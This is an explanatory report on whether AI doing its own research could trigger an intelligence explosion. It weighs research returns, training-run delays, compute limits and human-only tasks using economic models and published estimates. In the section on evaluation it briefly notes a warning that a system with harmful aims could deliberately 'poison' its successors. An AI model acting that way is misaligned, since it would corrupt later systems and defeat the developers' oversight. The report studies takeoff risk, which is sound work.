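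The tripling of software efficiency is in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year, for the initial training of small models, to tenfold, for everything that goes into a modern system. If research inputs triple each year, r is about 0.4 with the low estimate and 2.1 with the high one, so the choice of estimate alone determines whether the loop fades or explodes.

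Forethought had reached a more optimistic range in March 2025, using earlier estimates by Erdil and colleagues. Those estimates were 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best plan under constraints) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Forethought added a rough figure of 4 for algorithms in general, based on efficiency gains of 28 percent a year and growth of about 7 percent a year in the number of programmers and computer science graduates.

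Eth and Davidson then raised their estimate of r because the data leave out some improvements made after a model's initial training, as well as gains in ability. Counting the first might double r, and counting the second might double it again, which gave a best guess of 1 to 4. They cut this to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for a fixed supply of chips, and concluded that a software intelligence explosion was "at least decently likely". These adjustments are judgments rather than measurements, and they are as large as the differences between the underlying estimates.

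All of these values of r apply only once AI does all of the research. While people still do part of it, the loop is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much weaker using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI benchmarks. They estimate that doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points also double the amount of research done, which requires roughly 15 percent more research per point. They estimate that the actual gain has been around 9 percent per point since AI coding agents appeared, so doubling efficiency now multiplies the amount of research by only about 1.5. They call this calculation very rough and think the gain per point has been rising.

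### How long it would take to go ten times faster

Chan and colleagues work out what Ho and Whitfill's estimates would mean for the pace of progress. Averaging over the three subfields gives the λ of 1.40 mentioned earlier and a β of 1.01, so r is about 1.39 and λ − β is 0.39. Each time software quality doubles, its growth rate rises by a factor of

$$2^{0.39} \approx 1.31,$$

and the next doubling takes 1/1.31, or 76 percent, as long. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, software quality has to double

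$$\frac{\log_2 10}{0.39} \approx 8.5$$

times, which Chan and colleagues round up to nine. They take the length of the first doubling, 4.5 months, from a recent estimate of how fast training efficiency improves today. The nine doublings then last 4.5, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0, 1.5, 1.1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 months, and add up to

$$4.5 \times \frac{1-0.76^{9}}{1-0.76} \approx 17\ \text{months}.$$

By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Software would be about 500 times as good as at the start, compared with about 14 times if it had kept doubling every 4.5 months. The equation would then produce infinitely many more doublings in less than two months, so actual progress must diverge from the equation at around this point.

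The λ of 1.40 is probably too high. Ord caps λ at 1, and Ho and Whitfill call an exponent above 1 unrealistic. They hope that r may still be about right even if λ and β are both wrong, and there is a good statistical reason for this. When labor and software quality both grow steadily, their relative growth rates give r but not λ and β separately. A λ of 1.40 with a β of 1.01 fits such data just as well as a λ of 1 with a β of 0.72.

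Erdil and colleagues find that research inputs and productivity in the US economy rise so closely together that 67 years of observations contain about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent observations would.

Yet the exponents affect the timing, because the speed of the acceleration depends on their difference, λ − β, and not on their ratio. The next table repeats the calculation with other values. The first doubling takes 4.5 months in every row.

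| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Doublings | Months to a tenfold pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 9 | 17 |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 82% | 12 | 23 |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 1.39 | 91% | 24 | 44 |
| 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.10 | 94% | 37 | 67 |

With λ at its usual ceiling of 1 and the same r, reaching a tenfold pace takes 23 months instead of 17, a small difference compared with the other uncertainties. If λ is 0.5, though, it takes almost four years. If r is 1.1, it takes five and a half years even with λ at 1. All three of Ho and Whitfill's intervals include an r of 1.1, though the one for language models only just does. In this model, any r above 1 guarantees acceleration, but it may be slow enough for governments to pass laws while it's happening.

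The length of the first doubling matters as much as the exponents, because every later doubling scales with it. Chan and colleagues use the current pace of 4.5 months, which assumes that handing research over to millions of AI systems causes no immediate jump. Forethought guesses that full automation would quickly cut the doubling time to a month or two. If the first doubling takes one month, the 17 months shrink to about four, and the final pace is ten times a starting pace that was already several times today's.

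On the other hand, 4.5 months may be too short an estimate of how long software efficiency currently takes to double. It implies a more than sixfold improvement a year, while Ho and Whitfill assumed about threefold in their OpenAI calculation. At threefold a year, the first doubling takes 7.6 months, and Chan and colleagues' example takes 29 months instead of 17.

### Errors in r, and which way they push it

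Better software translates exactly into more labor only if A measures how cheaply a company can run its AI systems. In that case, halving the cost of running them doubles the number of researchers. But existing estimates of r use training efficiency, and a company that trains more efficiently usually gets a more capable system rather than more copies of the old one. Chan and colleagues assume that doubling training efficiency is worth as much as doubling the number of researchers, but call this assumption potentially questionable.

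Ho and Whitfill let labor grow as A raised to a power c, where c is usually assumed to equal 1. The growth rate then varies as A to the power cλ − β, so growth accelerates only if c times r, rather than r alone, exceeds 1. An r of 0.8 is enough for acceleration if c is above 1.25, while an r of 1.4 is not enough if c is below 0.71.

Nobody has measured c. It could be well above 1 if one brilliant researcher can make discoveries that no number of mediocre ones could. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely stay on topic, would arguably achieve little. But if A is meant to stand for intelligence itself, researchers would also have to measure its past growth differently. Ho and Whitfill think intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than training efficiency, which would lower r.

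Using the cost of running models as the measure might raise r. According to figures that Chan and colleagues cite, the price of running a model good enough to reach a given benchmark score has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. Part of that drop comes from better chips, but much comes from software. The estimates also leave out most gains from tools and from training after the initial phase, and including them would also raise r.

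Better software might also make AI better at improving software but at little else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities, such as optimizing algorithms, from the "broad" ones that matter to the wider economy. The feedback loop needs only narrow abilities, so r could be well above 1 and A could grow rapidly while AI remained far from superintelligence. This possibility weakens the link between r and takeoff speed, even if r is estimated correctly.

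The estimates of r are very likely too high, because some of the past gain in software efficiency depended on growth in computing power. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saves a lot of compute in large training runs but relatively little in small ones, so researchers who discovered it at a small scale might not have thought it was worth much. Forethought adds that each increase in scale may have opened up new easy discoveries, which a company with a fixed stock of chips would have to do without.

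Counting papers to measure research labor can make the estimate of r too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill note that transformers use residual connections, shortcuts between the layers of a network, which owe a lot to work in computer vision. A count limited to papers on language leaves out that work. The true r is higher than the estimate if the omitted labor grew more slowly than the counted labor, and lower if it grew faster. A paper count also leaves out people at AI companies who train models and publish nothing. Staff at the leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year, so if the number of papers grew more slowly than that, the estimated r is too high.

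The figure of 0.96 is based on OpenAI's own staff and compute, but OpenAI also builds on academic research, where the numbers of researchers and chips have probably grown more slowly than at the companies. Including academia would therefore raise the figure, perhaps above 1, though Ho and Whitfill also mention that outside ideas may be much less useful at the scale the companies work at.

Research labor may also follow progress instead of causing it, because researchers move into a field when it looks promising, as they did with language models. Erdil and colleagues see no good way to correct for this and think it could bias the result either way. For the US economy as a whole, they couldn't rule out that research inputs, as economists measure them, had no effect on productivity.

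The assumption of steady growth worries the researchers more, because they could test it on one case with much better data. Stockfish, a free chess program, has a detailed record of its strength and of how many tests its developers ran each day. Its efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and the number of daily tests by 23 percent, and the ratio of the two gives an r of about 2.4. A method that uses the whole record gives 0.825. The simple ratio overestimated r almost threefold because neither series grew steadily.

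AI's subfields have no such record, and Erdil and colleagues' estimates for them hardly differ from the simple ratio (1.44 against 1.45 in computer vision). If progress in AI has been as uneven as in chess, these estimates would be wrong in the same way as the ratio. Chess isn't a perfect comparison, since tests are closer to experiments than to labor. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, may also have sped up software progress recently, in which case an estimate of r averaged over earlier years would be too low. Still, chess is the best-documented case and it falls below the threshold, which counts against a software intelligence explosion.

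Even a correct estimate of r for today's research might not hold for long, because some kinds of improvement soon reach a limit. For example, Cunningham and colleagues point out that low-level code that already uses chips at 50 percent efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. They also consider an AI system that needs two processes, each using half of its compute. If AI research improves only one of them, even reducing that process's compute use to zero would only double overall efficiency, and progress would then stall until somebody improved the other. They therefore expect "growth spurts", with acceleration that starts and stops.

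The equation may also fail for enormous workforces. It sets no limit on how much research can happen at once, so infinitely many researchers would produce infinite progress immediately. Ho and Whitfill conclude that more statistical analysis of the existing data won't settle much and that researchers should run experiments. For example, they could train models with old and new algorithms on old and new data to find out how much of the progress credited to better software comes from better data. If most of it does, Ho and Whitfill would think an explosion less likely, unless AI systems can produce the better data too. The obstacle is cost, because checking whether a discovery works at the largest scale takes a training run of that size, which only a few companies can afford.

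## Delays that faster thinking does not remove

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple way for AI progress to become infinite by a fixed date. Suppose AI systems take over the work of making computers faster, and run on the computers they improve. Their first doubling of computer speed takes two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

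$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4\ \text{years}$$

All the doublings fit into four years, however many there are. Ord uses this toy model to show that growth of this kind depends on every part of the work speeding up along with the thinking. Suppose instead that each new generation of computers took at least three months to build. The rounds would then last 24, 12, 6, 3, 3 and 3 months, and so on. After four years the computers would be 32 times as fast, and from then on their speed would grow 16-fold every year. That is extremely quick, but it is ordinary exponential growth, so the speed would never become infinite.

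The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that infinitely many generations of computers can fit into a finite time even if speed doesn't double with each one. If speed grows with the square of the generation number, so that the tenth generation is 100 times as fast as the first and the twentieth 400 times, all the generations together take about 3.3 years. If the tenth is only 10 times as fast and the twentieth 20 times, the total time grows slowly but without limit. The hundredth generation is finished after about ten years and the millionth after about 29.

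Both models leave out a great deal. For example, chipmakers have needed more and more people and money to keep computers improving, and factories need time to switch to a new kind of chip.

### Generation time

Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. For AI, it is the time from one system starting work on its successor to that successor starting work on the next. The growth equation behind the estimates of r omits this delay and treats improvement as continuous, as if every discovery immediately made the AI researchers better. Ord compares the real process to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. When they are 30 meters apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, short enough for a smooth curve to describe the rise well. The steps in AI development may last months or years.

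Ord's theorem gives the exact conditions for growth without limit by a fixed date. Let Tₙ be the generation time of the nth round, and ΔAₙ the amount that round adds to capability. Such growth occurs if, and only if,

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n < \infty \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n = \infty.$$

Capability passes every finite level before a given date if and only if infinitely many rounds of improvement fit in before that date and their total gain has no upper limit. If the rounds shorten too slowly, only finitely many fit in, and capability is still finite on that date, however large the finite gain from each round.

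Ord gives an extreme example on each side. In both, the first round takes a year. In one example, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies capability by 2 raised to the power of its current level. Starting from 1, capability rises to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after four rounds, or about two years, it has 620 digits. Yet it never becomes infinite, because the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, has no upper limit. In the other example, the nth round takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, and adds only 1/n to capability. Capability gains about 2 points in two years and about 500 in a century. But all the rounds together take only 100.6 years, and by then capability has passed every finite level.

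For anyone making plans, the system with no end date would be much more alarming than the other. The theorem shows whether growth has an end date, but not how fast growth will be in the next few years.

In continuous equations, growth is rarely faster than exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date, though Ord's example with A log(A) is an exception. Such growth is common when improvement comes in rounds. One example is the equation dA/dt = A², with A starting at 1 and time in years. If improvement is continuous, A becomes infinite after one year. If the researchers collect their gains only once a year, A grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million in the fifth year. The growth rate rises every year, but A is always finite.

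Ord considers this the default for explosive growth. It requires only that gains increase more than proportionally with capability and that the generation time can't reach zero, which he thinks very likely. Some rounds of self-improvement already take only seconds, as when an AI system redesigns its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions. But a fixed model that keeps rewriting its scaffold would soon run out of improvements. Better methods for the main phase of training take months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades.

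If each round of AI development takes some minimum time and improves AI by a constant percentage, Ord expects an explosion to begin with exponential growth at the pace of human research. Growth would then speed up as AI shortens the rounds, become exponential again at a much faster rate once the rounds can't get any shorter, and finally level off.

In a July 2026 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion. But he doesn't find the milder possibilities reassuring, because even a constant tenfold speed-up in progress could be dangerously fast.

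The tables for r show doubling time, which is different from generation time. If r is 3 and the first doubling takes 30 days, the equation gives infinite growth before day 82, because the AI researchers in it benefit from each doubling immediately. Suppose they instead have to wait 90 days for a successor to be trained. Until it is ready, they are no better than they were on the first day, while the research gets harder, so they achieve only about two doublings in those 90 days.

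### Training runs

Training runs for the most capable models can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Faster thinking doesn't shorten a run directly, because the time goes into arithmetic on the chips, and each step starts from the parameters that the last one produced. Epoch AI found that training time for leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects the increase to stop around 2027, at about nine months, because a company considering a longer run would do better financially to wait and start with newer chips and methods.

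By the same logic, a company should want shorter runs if methods start improving much faster, since a model that trains for nine months would be out of date before it was finished. Forethought points out that companies could use better algorithms to shorten runs. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, for example, a company can cut a two-month run to 20 days and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more capable model.

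Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much these shorter runs would slow acceleration. Its central guess, with a wide range, is that software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To double the pace of the whole cycle, the company also has to halve the training time, which takes one more doubling. The pace therefore doubles after six software doublings instead of five. If progress would have accelerated without retraining, it still accelerates, but the acceleration takes about 20 percent longer.

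The extra software doubling that retraining adds matters more when acceleration is fast. If the pace would otherwise double with every software doubling, with retraining it takes two. In Chan and colleagues' example, retraining raises the number of software doublings needed to double the pace from about 2.6 to 3.6. By the same reasoning, the tenfold increase in pace would take about 23 months instead of 17.

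This calculation assumes that companies have been shortening their training runs all along. A second model drops that assumption. It starts with an AGI that took 100 days to train, at a time when software efficiency is already doubling about every month, and retrains the system continuously from then on. The table shows how many months pass before capability in the model becomes infinite. In reality, capability would reach some limit before then.

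| Software doublings before the pace doubles | Months without retraining | Months with retraining, first run 100 days | Months with retraining, first run 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the explosion last more than three times as long if the first training run took 100 days, and about twice as long if it took 30. Part of the increase comes from using half of the compute for training, which leaves only half for research and would roughly double the time even without any waiting. So with 30-day runs, the wait itself adds little except in the fastest case.

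The 100-day column looks more realistic for an early takeoff, because training runs have grown longer for years and companies have mostly used efficiency gains to build more capable models. They might quickly switch to shorter runs once AI does the research. But Forethought warns that retraining could slow progress much more than in its models if companies can't spread a run over enough chips to shorten it.

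A company can also improve a model without training a new one. It can reduce the compute each copy needs, for example by storing the model's parameters less precisely, and so run more copies almost immediately without retraining. Other improvements come from further training on particular skills, better prompts and better tools. Forethought cites an analysis which found that a single innovation of this kind often improved performance in a particular area as much as using five times the training compute would, and occasionally as much as using 100 times would.

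The speed of recent releases also suggests that improvements don't always have to wait for a long training run. OpenAI matched GPT-6 Astra's score with a much cheaper model in under three months, although it may have started training the newer model before it released the older one. Such updates may not be enough to take AI from AGI to superintelligence. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far they can go, and that there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes would delay progress.

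The need for better training data may cause a further delay. Today's models learn a lot from human writing and from examples by human experts. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that once AI is better than the experts, it will have to produce better data than any that exists. It predicts that this will slow an intelligence explosion without stopping it, because training by trial and error already produces some better-than-human data.

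### Experiments, evaluation and chips

Some experiments have to be done in sequence because the result of one determines what the next should test. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), a paper on how to tell when a huge crash program could build AGI, identified this as a limit on what money can achieve. Extra resources let researchers try several promising approaches at once, but they help much less if problems have to be solved in order or if a test needs a long period of training in the physical world.

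Faster AI shortens the thinking between experiments. Suppose a team runs 12 experiments in a row, each needing three days on the chips and four days of human analysis, for a total of 84 days. AI that does the analysis 60 times as fast would cut the total to about 37 days, nearly all of it spent waiting for the chips. Even instant analysis would save less than one more day.

Better thinking could still shorten the wait. Forethought expects AI researchers to find mistakes in an experiment before it starts, get more out of each result, and stop a run as soon as it has answered the question. Skipping half of the 12 experiments would cut the 37 days to 18. A shortage of chips would lengthen the wait again.

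How long it takes to evaluate a new system, which means testing what it can do and whether it is safe, depends on the test. If the test is a three-month project, it would take a person about 500 working hours. An AI system that worked six times as fast, day and night, could attempt it in about three and a half days if it never had to wait for an experiment. But somebody first has to write the test and decide what counts as success. Ord notes that the tasks METR uses to measure how long a job AI can complete take a person at most 16 hours.

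A company in a hurry could also test less, but mistakes could then carry over from one generation of AI systems to the next. Chan and colleagues also warn that a system with harmful aims could deliberately "poison" its successors.

Faster AI helps least with making chips, although Solomonoff's model was about chips. AI already helps design them, and Chan and colleagues think it could speed up production by improving robots. But new hardware still depends on manufacturing and construction that take years, so a takeoff of a few months would have to rely almost entirely on chips that already exist or are about to leave the factory.

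### How many researchers can work at once

A company that can't make its experiments shorter might try to run more of them at once. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that research can be divided only so far at any given time. Doubling the number of factories and workers can at least double the output of goods, because the new ones can repeat what the existing ones do, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds no new discovery.

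The growth equation allows for some duplication through λ, but it sets no limit on how much research can happen at once. Trammell finds this implausible and gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulation of the factory would let them run many tests at once, but someone would have to build the simulation first.

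Trammell calls such aids "parallelization technology" and gives Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents as an example from AI. In this model, the amount of useful research depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology for dividing up their work. Three outcomes are possible after AI takes over the research.

- If the technology for dividing up work improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the results from the standard equation still hold.
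- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than AI software, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

In Trammell's model, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion, as it does in the standard model, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one. Trammell thinks that fields have usually been short of researchers rather than of ways to divide the work. If so, the limit on dividing work never had much effect on their growth, and we can learn little from their historical data about where that limit lies.

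Forethought has suggested that λ could fall as the number of AI researchers grows, if they start with the tasks that are easiest to divide and each additional researcher gets work that is harder to share.

AI systems should be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of education, and can share code and records of experiments. Trammell therefore expects the number of researchers who can work together to jump sharply when AI takes over research. But that would raise the limit only once, and raising it further would take more research.

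Identical copies of a model also tend to have the same ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Copies of today's models are much more alike than the members of a human team, though developers may eventually be able to make them more varied than people.

A company with enough chips also could not avoid the problem by trying everything at once. Trammell considers a model with ten trillion parameters, each either on or off. Storing every possible version would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

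Nobody has measured how many AI researchers can usefully work at once, but Trammell proposes an experiment. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, train more efficiently, and measure how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. This would show the group size at which additional agents mostly repeat each other's work, and whether better coordination tools raise it. The fixed time matters because the problem also gets harder over a longer period, so the results would not separate λ from β.

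*GitSwarm* (2026) shows why the experiment would need careful design. Its agents shared a store of code and results while working on AI research tasks that lasted several hours, including training a small language model. Their solutions improved, but *GitSwarm* cautions that this alone doesn't show how much the agents gained from earlier agents' discoveries. To find out, researchers would have to trace which experiments led to which decisions, or compare the agents with a group that shared nothing.

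### Why a limit on copies makes speed more valuable

If only a limited number of AI researchers can work together usefully, a company that can run more copies than that should run fewer, faster ones. Suppose it can run a million copies at human speed, but only 100,000 would be useful. By Steinhardt's estimate of the tradeoff between copies and speed, the company could replace every ten copies with one that runs 4.6 times as fast. It would still have 100,000 researchers, and the thinking part of its research would go 4.6 times as fast. If there were no limit on useful copies and λ were 1, the same swap would cut the pace by more than half.

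The company could do the same with later improvements in efficiency. Each time its software became twice as efficient, it could make its 100,000 researchers about 1.6 times as fast instead of doubling their number. In the growth equation, this replaces λ with two thirds, so progress accelerates only if β is below two thirds. In the earlier example, where λ was 1 and β was 0.72, r would fall from 1.39 to 0.93, and progress would gradually slow instead of accelerating.

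Even this assumes that copies can always be traded for speed at the same rate, which can't continue forever because a chip needs some minimum time to produce each token. It also counts only thinking time. If training runs and experiments take up half of a research cycle, researchers who think 4.6 times as fast shorten the whole cycle by about 40 percent.

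## Computing power and human-only tasks as limits

If half of a research cycle goes on waiting for chips, faster thinking can at most double the pace. Engineers know the general rule as Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. When a share p of a job becomes s times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole job becomes

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

times as fast. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI learns to do 80 percent of the work 100 times as fast. The project now takes 20.8 days, of which the AI's part is less than one, so the whole is about 4.8 times as fast. An infinitely fast AI would raise that only to 5.

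Whether the limit stays at 5 depends on what fills the other 20 days. If chips are running an experiment that nobody can shorten or skip, the limit is fixed. If people are doing tasks that AI can't do yet, the limit rises whenever AI learns to do another one. Once AI takes over half of that work, the project takes 10.9 days and the limit rises to 10. If people keep only 1 percent of the project, the limit is 100.

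### Complements and substitutes

Amdahl's law assumes that every part of the job has to be done in full. But in research, people can often make up for a shortage of one thing with more of another, for example by planning one experiment carefully instead of running three. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, meaning one can largely stand in for the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, meaning more of one is worth little without more of the other.

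The table shows how much research effort grows if a company multiplies its research labor but gets no more compute. The figures come from the economists' standard formula, on the assumption that labor and compute matter equally at the start.

| σ | Effort with twice the labor | Effort with 1,000 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 32 |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 330 |

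The last three rows give similar results for a company that doubles its staff, but for one that suddenly has a thousand times as many researchers, they range from a modest gain to a very large one. If σ is below 1, effort cannot exceed a certain ceiling, however many researchers there are. AI companies have plenty of experience with doubling their staff but none with multiplying it by a thousand.

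### Compute for experiments

AI researchers need compute because they usually can't tell by reasoning alone whether an idea will work. A new training method may seem promising but fail, or it may help a small model but not a large one. Researchers therefore compare a model trained with the new method to one trained without it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and 10 percent to the final training of models. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar. A huge AI workforce would produce ideas much faster than its company could add chips to test them.

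Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ, which describes how well labor can replace research compute. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and they looked at how much companies shifted toward compute in response. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, compute per employee should rise by σ percent.

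They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Staff numbers came from a business database, and compute prices came from rental rates for the chips each company was probably using. Wages came from financial statements where available, and otherwise from job postings and salary websites.

Whitfill and Wu analyzed the data in two ways. In the first, researchers need compute, and the estimated σ is 2.58, which makes labor and compute strong substitutes. In the second, researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. The number of these a company can run is its research compute divided by the compute it uses for training, so it falls as training runs grow. Here the estimated σ is −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of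 zero would make labor and large experiments perfect complements.

The two results differ because the price of a unit of compute fell while the price of a large experiment rose. If compute becomes ten times cheaper but the largest training runs become 100 times bigger, a test at full scale costs ten times as much as before. Over the same years, companies shifted their spending from staff to compute. If the price is measured per unit of compute, they bought more of something that had become cheaper, as they would if compute and staff were substitutes. If it is measured per large experiment, they spent more on something that had become more expensive because they couldn't do without it.

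Which version is right depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If σ is above 1, compute doesn't stop the loop, and progress accelerates whenever r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps research effort. Progress could then keep accelerating only if ideas became easier to find over time, in which case a constant number of human researchers could have produced this acceleration on their own. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

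The data can't settle this question. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at most of the companies, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite would put it at nine times the compute used for final training runs. An error that large wouldn't affect the results if the ratio had stayed the same over the years, because the method uses only changes. But a constant ratio would also mean that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and that number is one of the two inputs in the second version. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their second estimate could be "badly wrong" for this reason.

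The first estimate is also uncertain. If compute prices are calculated differently, σ falls from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold but too close to it to count as evidence for complements. There is also a statistical reason to doubt the first estimate. If compute alone were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the result, but it changed it completely. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

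### Ways around a shortage of compute

Researchers already avoid most full-scale tests by running small ones and extrapolating, which Whitfill and Wu allow for. If a run a thousandth of the full size gives reliable answers, the same chips can do a thousand times as many useful experiments. But this raises the limit on experiments only once. For acceleration to continue, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, so that ever smaller runs were enough. Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly produce better extrapolations, and note that some already work from very small scales.

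Past improvements are less encouraging, since some of them, like the transformer, help mainly at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that methods for the first phase of training have improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models, compared with 1.5-fold for small ones. They also describe an extreme case in which a better algorithm helps only if the company has enough training compute to take advantage of it. In that case, AI research could produce brilliant algorithms, but capabilities would still stagnate until more chips arrived.

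They also offer a more hopeful explanation. Companies were rapidly adding chips during those years, so researchers had good reason to look for methods that help at large scale. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would instead look for methods that help at their current scale, though no leading company has had to work under that limit for long.

Better algorithms let each experiment use less compute, but they also let the company get more from its largest training run, so a test that has to keep up with that run takes the same share of the chips as before. The company could instead make its largest runs smaller. Under Whitfill and Wu's formula, halving the compute for training doubles the number of large experiments that the remaining chips can run. The resulting model would be less capable unless better algorithms made up the difference.

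AI researchers might also choose their experiments better. Suppose one experiment in 20 leads to an improvement. Researchers who raised that rate to one in five would make four times as many discoveries with the same chips. Such a gain is plausible, since there is evidence that AI can already predict the success of research ideas better than experts in some situations. But better choices can increase the number of discoveries at most 20-fold, because at that point every experiment succeeds. Further gains would have to come from bigger discoveries.

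None of these replies shows that AI can avoid the compute limit forever, but a few large one-time gains could be enough for a short takeoff if superintelligence is close to AGI.

### Tasks that only people can do

The other possible limit is the work that AI still can't do. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models research as many different tasks, some done by people and some by machines. If the machines become infinitely good, the pace of research rises by at most

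$$\left(\frac{1}{\text{share of spending on other tasks}}\right)^{1/(1-\sigma)},$$

where σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With σ at 0, this is Amdahl's law. Jones mostly uses 0.5, which is roughly the median estimate across hundreds of scientific and technical fields. That estimate comes from differences between the people on research teams, so it may not carry over to machines.

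Jones assumes that people account for two thirds of research spending and machines for one third. The table shows what happens if AI becomes infinitely good at more and more of the work.

| Work that AI does infinitely well | Share left | Limit if σ is 0 | Limit if σ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of today's machine work | 5/6 | 1.2 times | 1.44 times |
| All of today's machine work | 2/3 | 1.5 times | 2.25 times |
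| That, and a quarter of human work | 1/2 | 2 times | 4 times |
| That, and 90 percent of human work | 1/15 | 15 times | 225 times |

The limits in the last column are higher because researchers can do more of the work that AI has made easier and manage with less of the rest. Even so, AI has to take over about half of the human tasks before a tenfold speed-up is possible, no matter how intelligent it is. The productivity AI needs to reach tenfold then falls steeply, from almost infinite with half of the tasks automated to about ten times that of today's machines with 80 percent automated.

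Jones also offers simple evidence that research tasks are complements. A computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take a person a lifetime by hand, but economics hasn't sped up by nearly as much. Jones expects superintelligence to speed up pure mathematics and software design enormously, because nearly all of the work is thinking, and to speed up drug development and particle physics much less. AI research is somewhere in between, since it is largely writing software but also needs experiments.

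All these figures describe the immediate gain. If research gets harder as it advances, that gain shrinks over time unless something keeps renewing it.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI can keep renewing it. Like Chan and colleagues, Tadepalli doubts the usual growth equation's implication that enough mediocre researchers could replace a brilliant one, and therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much AI gets done per unit of compute on the tasks it can do.

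Each kind of progress raises a different ceiling. Let L be the number of human researchers, X the amount of AI labor, measured in equivalent researchers, and α the share of tasks that AI can do. Then

$$\text{research output} \le L + X \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{research output} \le \frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}.$$

If only efficiency improves, X grows, but the tasks left to people soon limit progress. Improving capability alone raises the second ceiling, but the company then has to spread the same amount of AI labor over more and more tasks. Efficiency gains act like adding AI researchers, and research that keeps getting harder needs a growing number of them.

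Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61, taken from an existing model of how automation affects the economy. If AI can do 80 percent of the tasks, the second ceiling is about 62 times the output of the human researchers alone, compared with 5 times under Amdahl's law. People always keep some of the tasks in this model, but their share can shrink toward zero, which raises the ceiling. Progress can therefore accelerate without AI ever taking over all of the research.

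For AI systems to speed up their own development with fixed chips and a fixed human staff, both the amount of AI labor and the ceiling set by human tasks have to rise fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of research. Each time cumulative research effort doubles, AI labor must more than double (the efficiency condition), and the human-task ceiling must too (the capability condition). The number of times AI labor doubles for each doubling of research effort is called the efficiency returns, and the equivalent number for the human-task ceiling is called the capability returns, so both returns must be above 1.

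Tadepalli combines four estimates of how fast AI becomes cheaper to run or train at a given level of performance, and gets a continuous efficiency growth rate of 0.92 a year, or about 2.5-fold annually. Research staff at AI companies has grown at a rate of 0.86 a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

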